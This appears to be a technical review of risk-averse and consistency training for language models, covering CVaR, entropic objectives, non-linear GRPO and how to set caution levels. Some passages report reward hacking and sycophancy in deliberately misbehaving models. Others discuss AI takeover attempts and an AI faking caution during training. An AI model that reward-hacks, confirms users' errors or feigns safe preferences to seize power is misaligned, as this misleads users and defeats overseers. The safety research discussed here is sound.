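Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader case for training models to be self-consistent. They mainly want consistency across related prompts, not across repeated answers to the same prompt. For example, a model should give the same verdict on a calculation whether or not the user has suggested an answer, and it should reject statements that contradict a fact it has just learned. Their basic objective adds a consistency term to ordinary training, which is 0 when a set of answers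 fits together and −1 when it doesn't. A judge can often tell that two answers conflict without knowing which is right, so the method can work where no reference answers exist.

They also argue that a model whose behaviour matches its own explanations would be easier to audit, and that this could justify some loss of accuracy in high-stakes uses. This kind of consistency allows variety. A model can write 16 different stories and still give the same medical advice however a patient words the question.

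A model can be consistently wrong. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, training it to agree with its most common answer will make it wrong every time. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on models deliberately trained to misbehave. One method trains a model's internal activations on a prompt with a misleading cue to match those on the same prompt without the cue. It reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in a task's scoring, in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 percentage points. But it increased sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer, in 18 of 20 runs, by an average of 19 points. Across all the methods, only 25% of 174 runs reduced sycophancy.

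Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking takes many forms that don't persist when the wording changes, whereas agreeing with the user is one simple habit that does. However, these models were already sycophantic on the prompts without misleading cues, so the training copied the sycophancy from their responses to those prompts. In a comparison of Llama models, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base versions and hardly changed in the versions that had already been post-trained.

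Pres and colleagues cite this result and name further risks. A model could avoid contradicting itself by giving overly conservative answers, become too rigid, or follow a coherent but unsafe policy. They therefore recommend combining consistency with training that rewards helpful and specific answers. That seems right, because consistency makes a model's errors easier to find and predict but does not correct them.

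### Models that are themselves risk-averse

Training a model with a cautious objective is different from training it to make cautious choices. Applying CVaR to film reviews makes low scores rarer, but it doesn't train the model to prefer a sure payment to a gamble. Conversely, ordinary average-reward training can produce a model that avoids gambles if choosing the sure option earns a higher reward.

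Some AI safety researchers propose training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that rebellion would be unattractive to an AI that turns out to have harmful goals. One suggestion is to value an amount w at 1 − exp(−aw), which is equivalent to using the entropic objective with κ = −a, applied to resources instead of reward. If a is 0.01 per dollar, a sure $70 is worth more to the AI than an even chance of any sum, however large. Developers could then pay such an AI modest sums to cooperate, or to reveal its real goals, and it would prefer these to a takeover attempt that might fail.

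The main objection is that the preference may not generalise. Developers would have to train it on choices with small stakes, and an AI with harmful goals might imitate caution during training or abandon it when it had a real chance to gain power. Even if the preference held, it would not deter an AI that was almost certain to succeed in taking power, so it might only delay an attempt. Critics also worry that an AI this cautious would be less useful for work that involves risking resources.

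## How can the degree of caution be set?

Developers can set the degree of caution during training by adjusting λ, κ or α, or after training by changing how they sample and select answers. No formula gives the right setting, but researchers in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning have spent decades developing methods for choosing one and have described how those methods fail.

### From exponential utility to whole distributions

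Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average total reward, or return, that an agent collects over a series of steps. In 1972, Howard and Matheson replaced this average with the entropic objective. It works well for long tasks because exp(κ(r₁ + r₂)) equals exp(κr₁) × exp(κr₂). The rewards an agent has already collected multiply the value of every remaining option by the same factor, so they don't affect which option is best. The agent can therefore plan one step at a time, as it can with the average.

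Later researchers penalised the variance of the return. In 2015, Tamar and colleagues published a way to train on CVaR directly. Their algorithm runs a batch of attempts and updates the policy using only the fraction α with the lowest returns.

Distributional methods learn the whole spread of returns, usually as a set of quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the return that one attempt in ten falls below. In their review, Liu and colleagues single out IQN, a 2018 method that estimates the quantiles and calculates risk measures from them. More recent agents take the desired risk level as an input.

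### Why variance is hard to optimise

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) prove in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy under a limit on variance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. For example, an agent might stop with nothing half of the time and otherwise go through five steps worth 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 points, choosing at each step whether to gain or lose the points. The total has zero variance only if the gains and losses cancel, as in 5 + 8 − 3 − 4 − 6, so the agent has to split the numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each extra step doubles the number of possible splits.

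Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give algorithms that are practical when the rewards are small whole numbers. But *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the general problem as still lacking an efficient method.

This difficulty mainly affects agents that collect rewards at several steps. A language model that gets one score for a whole answer has no separate rewards to balance.

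### When the best plan changes midway

Long tasks cause another problem, because a plan that is best at the start may no longer be best halfway through. In an example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, an agent first receives 0 or 1 point with equal chance, and can then take one more point or decline it. If it takes the point after a 0 and declines it after a 1, its total is always 1. Always taking the point is worth 1.5 − 0.25λ, where λ is the weight on the variance penalty, so the first plan is better when λ is above 2. But once the agent has received a 1, no uncertainty remains, and declining the second point only lowers its total.

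CVaR has the same problem. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 10 with equal chance, then chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that gives 0 or 10 with equal chance. At α = 0.5, the best plan is to gamble after a bad start, because the bad starts make up the worst half of all outcomes and average 5 with the gamble but 4 without it. But if the agent recalculates CVaR after a bad start, the worst half of the gamble averages 0, so it takes the sure 4.

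The agent can solve this by keeping track of past rewards and adjusting its risk level based on them. After the bad start, every remaining outcome belongs to the worst half, so the agent should maximise the plain average. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, explain that for this reason the best CVaR policy generally depends on history. A language model can read everything it has written so far, but an agent built on one would also need a record of its rewards.

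### Training that never sees success

The CVaR method also discards most of its data, including the successes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this "blindness to success" and illustrates it with a maze in which reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses 1. A shortcut passes a guard post, where in 20% of attempts a guard takes away an average of 32 points. The shortcut has the higher average return, but the long route is better under CVaR at α = 0.05. However, the algorithm learns only from the worst 5% of attempts, which are those that met the guard or never reached the target, so it never learns from attempts that succeeded by the long route.

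Learning can also stop completely. The update weights each of the worst attempts by its return minus the cut-off, so if they all have the same return, every weight is zero. This happened in the maze, where as many as 90% of attempts reached neither the target nor the guard. Greenberg and colleagues calculate that with 400 attempts per batch, α = 0.05 and a quarter of attempts tied for the lowest return, the chance of any progress in a million updates is below one in ten million. They report similar limitations in distributional methods.

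Their first remedy is to start at α = 1 and slowly lower it to the target. Risk-averse RLHF uses such a schedule. The second is to make the conditions harder without dropping the agent's successes, for example by running more attempts in which the guard is present. For a language model, the prompts are the conditions and the answers are the agent's choices, so the equivalent would be to train more on hard prompts but keep the good answers to them.

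Luo and Delage's 2026 method relies on the fact that CVaR at level α is the average of the quantiles below α. An algorithm can learn these quantiles step by step from every attempt. In the simplest version of their update, an action at level 0.1 gets +0.1 credit if the outcome reaches the predicted quantile and −0.9 if it falls short. Successes therefore contribute to learning, and the credits average to zero when one outcome in ten falls short. The full method combines this update with the ordinary CVaR update.

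In a similar maze, with α = 0.1 and 20 attempts per update, ordinary CVaR training could learn from only two attempts per update and never learned a reasonable policy. The combined method quickly settled on the safe route. It also had the best CVaR in a simulated moon landing, where one side of the landing area added a large random bonus or loss. Luo and Delage have not proved that their quantile update converges to the best policy, and they tested it only on small control tasks, not on language models.

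### One model with an adjustable risk level

A developer who trains a model at a fixed α has to retrain it to change α. Liu and colleagues instead train one language model that takes α as an input. Their method applies the threshold form of CVaR to G, an answer's reward minus its share of the KL penalty.

For a given threshold η, an answer with score G has the value η − max(η − G, 0)/α, and CVaR is the highest average value that any threshold gives. Suppose η is 5 and α is 0.2. Answers that score 6 and 10 both have a value of 5, and one that scores 4 has a value of 0. Each point below the threshold lowers the value by five, while points above it don't change the value. Training still uses all the answers, because those above the threshold have a higher value than those below it.

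A small network predicts the threshold from the prompt and α. The update raises the prediction when fewer than a fraction α of the answers fall below it, and lowers it when more do. With 32 answers per prompt and α = 0.2, the prediction settles where about six answers fall below it.

The risk level enters the model through its weights. Liu and colleagues freeze each original weight matrix W₀ in the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another, and add a mixture of five small adjustments Uₖ:

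W(α) = W₀ + c Σ mₖ(α) Uₖ,

where c is a fixed scale. A second small network turns α into the five mixing weights mₖ, which are positive and add up to 1. The additions increase the size of a 70-million-parameter model by about 1% and its training time by about 8%.

During training, α was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The table shows results for Pythia-70M at two values of α not used in training. As in the earlier results for this model, each score is an average over the worst fifth or worst four-fifths of 64 answers, and higher is better.

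| Method | Safety, α = 0.2 | Safety, α = 0.8 | Films, α = 0.2 | Films, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Untrained model, with α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Blend of two fixed-α policies | 7.20 | 8.54 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| One policy, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Separate policy for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
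| One adjustable policy | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable policy nearly matched the separately trained ones, with gaps much smaller than the variation between training runs. On the safety task, an AI judge preferred the separate policies' answers in 52% to 56% of comparisons.

On safety, the policy trained only at α = 0.1 did about as well as the adjustable one at both levels. Adjusting α did change the model's behaviour. When Liu and colleagues raised it from 0.16 to 0.46, the average safety of the worst fifth of answers fell from 8.55 to 6.12. But the broader average barely improved, so there was no reason to choose a higher α on this task. Of the three tasks, adjusting α seems useful only for film reviews, and the gain there is still within the noise.

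The blend did worse because it averages the logits of two policies. With equal weights, this amounts to taking the square root of the product of their probabilities. Suppose a cautious policy gives a safe answer 98% of the time, a bold one gives a risky answer 98% of the time, and each gives a balanced answer 1% of the time. An equal blend gives the balanced answer only about 5% of the time, and either the safe or the risky answer the rest of the time.

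Most of the tests used the 70-million-parameter model. There is reason to doubt the results for larger models. They have the oddly constant gaps described earlier, and before any risk-averse training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 0.13 points higher on safety than Pythia-70M, although it is over a hundred times larger and was already trained to follow instructions.

### Does α change the best policy?

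In theory, the choice of α should not change which policy is best in this method. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to G, which already includes the KL penalty. Under the ordinary KL-penalised optimum π\*, G = r − β log(π\*/π_ref) equals β log Z for every answer to a prompt, so its CVaR is also β log Z at every α. No policy can do better, because CVaR never exceeds the average of G, which never exceeds β log Z.

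The differences between risk levels must then arise because training stops before reaching the optimum or because the model is too limited to represent it. This makes the effect of α hard to predict for a larger model or a longer training run.

A developer could avoid this by applying CVaR to the reward alone and subtracting the KL penalty separately. For a threshold η, the best policy is then proportional to

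π_ref(y) exp(min(r(y), η) / (αβ)).

This policy makes answers below the threshold rarer and leaves the others in their original proportions to one another. In ordinary training with a small β, a small difference between two good answers can decide which one the model keeps producing, and this policy would prevent that. The drawback is that it would not favor an excellent answer over an adequate one. This is a derivation and would need testing on real models.

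### A general recipe: non-linear GRPO

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) provides one algorithm for many such objectives. It replaces each answer's reward with the rate at which the objective would change if that answer became slightly more likely, and otherwise leaves GRPO unchanged. This rate is the reward itself when the objective is the average reward, and it gives the RS-GRPO advantage, apart from scale, when the objective is entropic.

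The table applies the rule to four answers that score 3, 6, 6 and 10. The values are relative to the group's average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Objective | Score 3 | Each score of 6 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −3.25 | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | −3.69 | 0.36 | 2.96 |
| Entropic, κ = −1 | −2.63 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | −4.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
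| Best of four | −1.83 | −1.64 | 5.11 |

The cautious objectives reinforce the two ordinary answers, while the average and best-of-four objectives make them less likely. CVaR treats 6 and 10 alike.

The group must be large enough that the worst fraction contains at least one answer. Takakura and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, and 10% of eight is less than one answer. The right values of λ and κ depend on the units of the reward, but the right α does not.

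Takakura and colleagues prove that idealised training approaches the best policy if the objective is concave, meaning that a mixture of two policies is worth at least the average of their values. Best-of-N and the risk-seeking entropic objective meet this condition, but the three risk-averse objectives generally don't. With rewards of 1 and 0 and α = 0.4, a policy that is always wrong has a CVaR of 0 and one that is always right has a CVaR of 1. An even mixture has a CVaR of 0, below the average of 0.5, so training can get stuck on the way from one to the other.

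Takakura and colleagues mainly used the method to prepare models for users with different tastes. Suppose an answer is a number y between 0 and 1, one user's score is 1 − y², and the other's is 1 − (1 − y)². Training on the average reward always gives the answer 0.5, which scores 0.75 with both users. If each user will pick the better of two answers, the best policy spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1. Each user's pick then scores 0.83 on average, while a single answer from that policy averages only 0.67.

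In an experiment with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, half of the reward favoured answers of about 50 tokens and the other half favoured answers of about 150. Ordinary GRPO produced only medium-length answers, while training for best-of-N produced both short and long ones. Another model, trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, did better than one trained the ordinary way when users could choose among four answers, but not when they saw only one.

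### What can change after training?

Temperature is the simplest control. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a temperature of 2 turns a 9:1 preference into 3:1. Raising the temperature can bring back good answers that training made somewhat rarer, but it also brings back mistakes. Suppose each of 100 tokens has a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the answer. The chance of avoiding all such errors is 90% at T = 1, but only 37% at T = 1.5. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a higher temperature recovered only part of what the trained model had lost.

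Asking for several answers in one reply helps the model avoid repeating itself, because each new answer is generated with the earlier ones in context. Someone who asks separately for ten metaphors about time may get a river eight times, while a single request for ten different metaphors should produce it once. This can recover ideas that the model is still able to produce but rarely gives first. Different users may still receive much the same list.

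Choosing among samples makes use of whatever variety the model still has, though it can't restore what was lost. It can also make the model safer. If one answer in ten is harmful and a reliable checker picks from four independent answers, it will have no harmless answer to pick in only one case in 10,000.

Selection can also replace some of the reward training. One variant, soft best-of-N, picks an answer with probability proportional to π(y) exp(r(y)/τ), where a smaller τ means stricter selection. Applied to the KL-penalised optimum with the same reward, it gives a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β + r(y)/τ). With β and τ both at 0.2, this matches training at β = 0.1. A developer can therefore train with a larger β and narrow the answers later, though this requires extra samples. Broadening them again is harder because none of these controls can recover an answer whose probability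 has fallen almost to zero. The developer would have to return to an earlier version of the model or train it again.

### A procedure for choosing a setting

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't determine which α developers should use. They note that people in other fields usually follow regulation or compare several values, and that energy planners often test levels from 0.1 down to 0.01. Developers of language models can make a similar comparison by measuring the benefits and drawbacks of each setting.

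The first step is to collect prompts that the model has not trained on, in the proportions that real users would send them, and sample perhaps 64 answers to each prompt at every setting. The settings can vary β, temperature and the number of samples, as well as λ, κ or α. A grader that was not used in training should score the answers.

For each prompt, the developer then calculates the average score, the average of the worst fifth of scores, and the expected best score among k answers, and averages each of these across prompts. The expected best score is a weighted sum of the n scores, in which the i-th lowest score has the weight C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This weight is the share of all groups of k answers in which that answer scores highest. Because extreme scores are partly due to luck, a second grader should score the answers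 that the first one ranked highest and lowest.

Suppose the results look like this:

| Setting | Average | Worst fifth | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Neutral | 6.5 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| Bold | 6.3 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| High temperature | 6.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 |

The bold setting beats high temperature on every measure, so the developer can drop high temperature. Moving from neutral to cautious lowers the average by 0.3 points and raises the worst fifth by 1.1. If the developer rates settings by a weighted average of those two measures, cautious rates higher than neutral when the worst fifth gets more than about 21% of the weight.

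The best-of-four column assumes the best answer is always chosen, while real selection falls between that and a random pick. Here the bold setting does better than the neutral one once selection achieves more than a fifth of the possible gain from the average answer to the best.

Detecting rare disasters requires a separate, larger test. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers, a developer needs about 3,000 answers to the prompts where it might occur. The developer should also run a final test of the chosen setting on new prompts, since part of the winner's lead in any comparison is probably due to chance.
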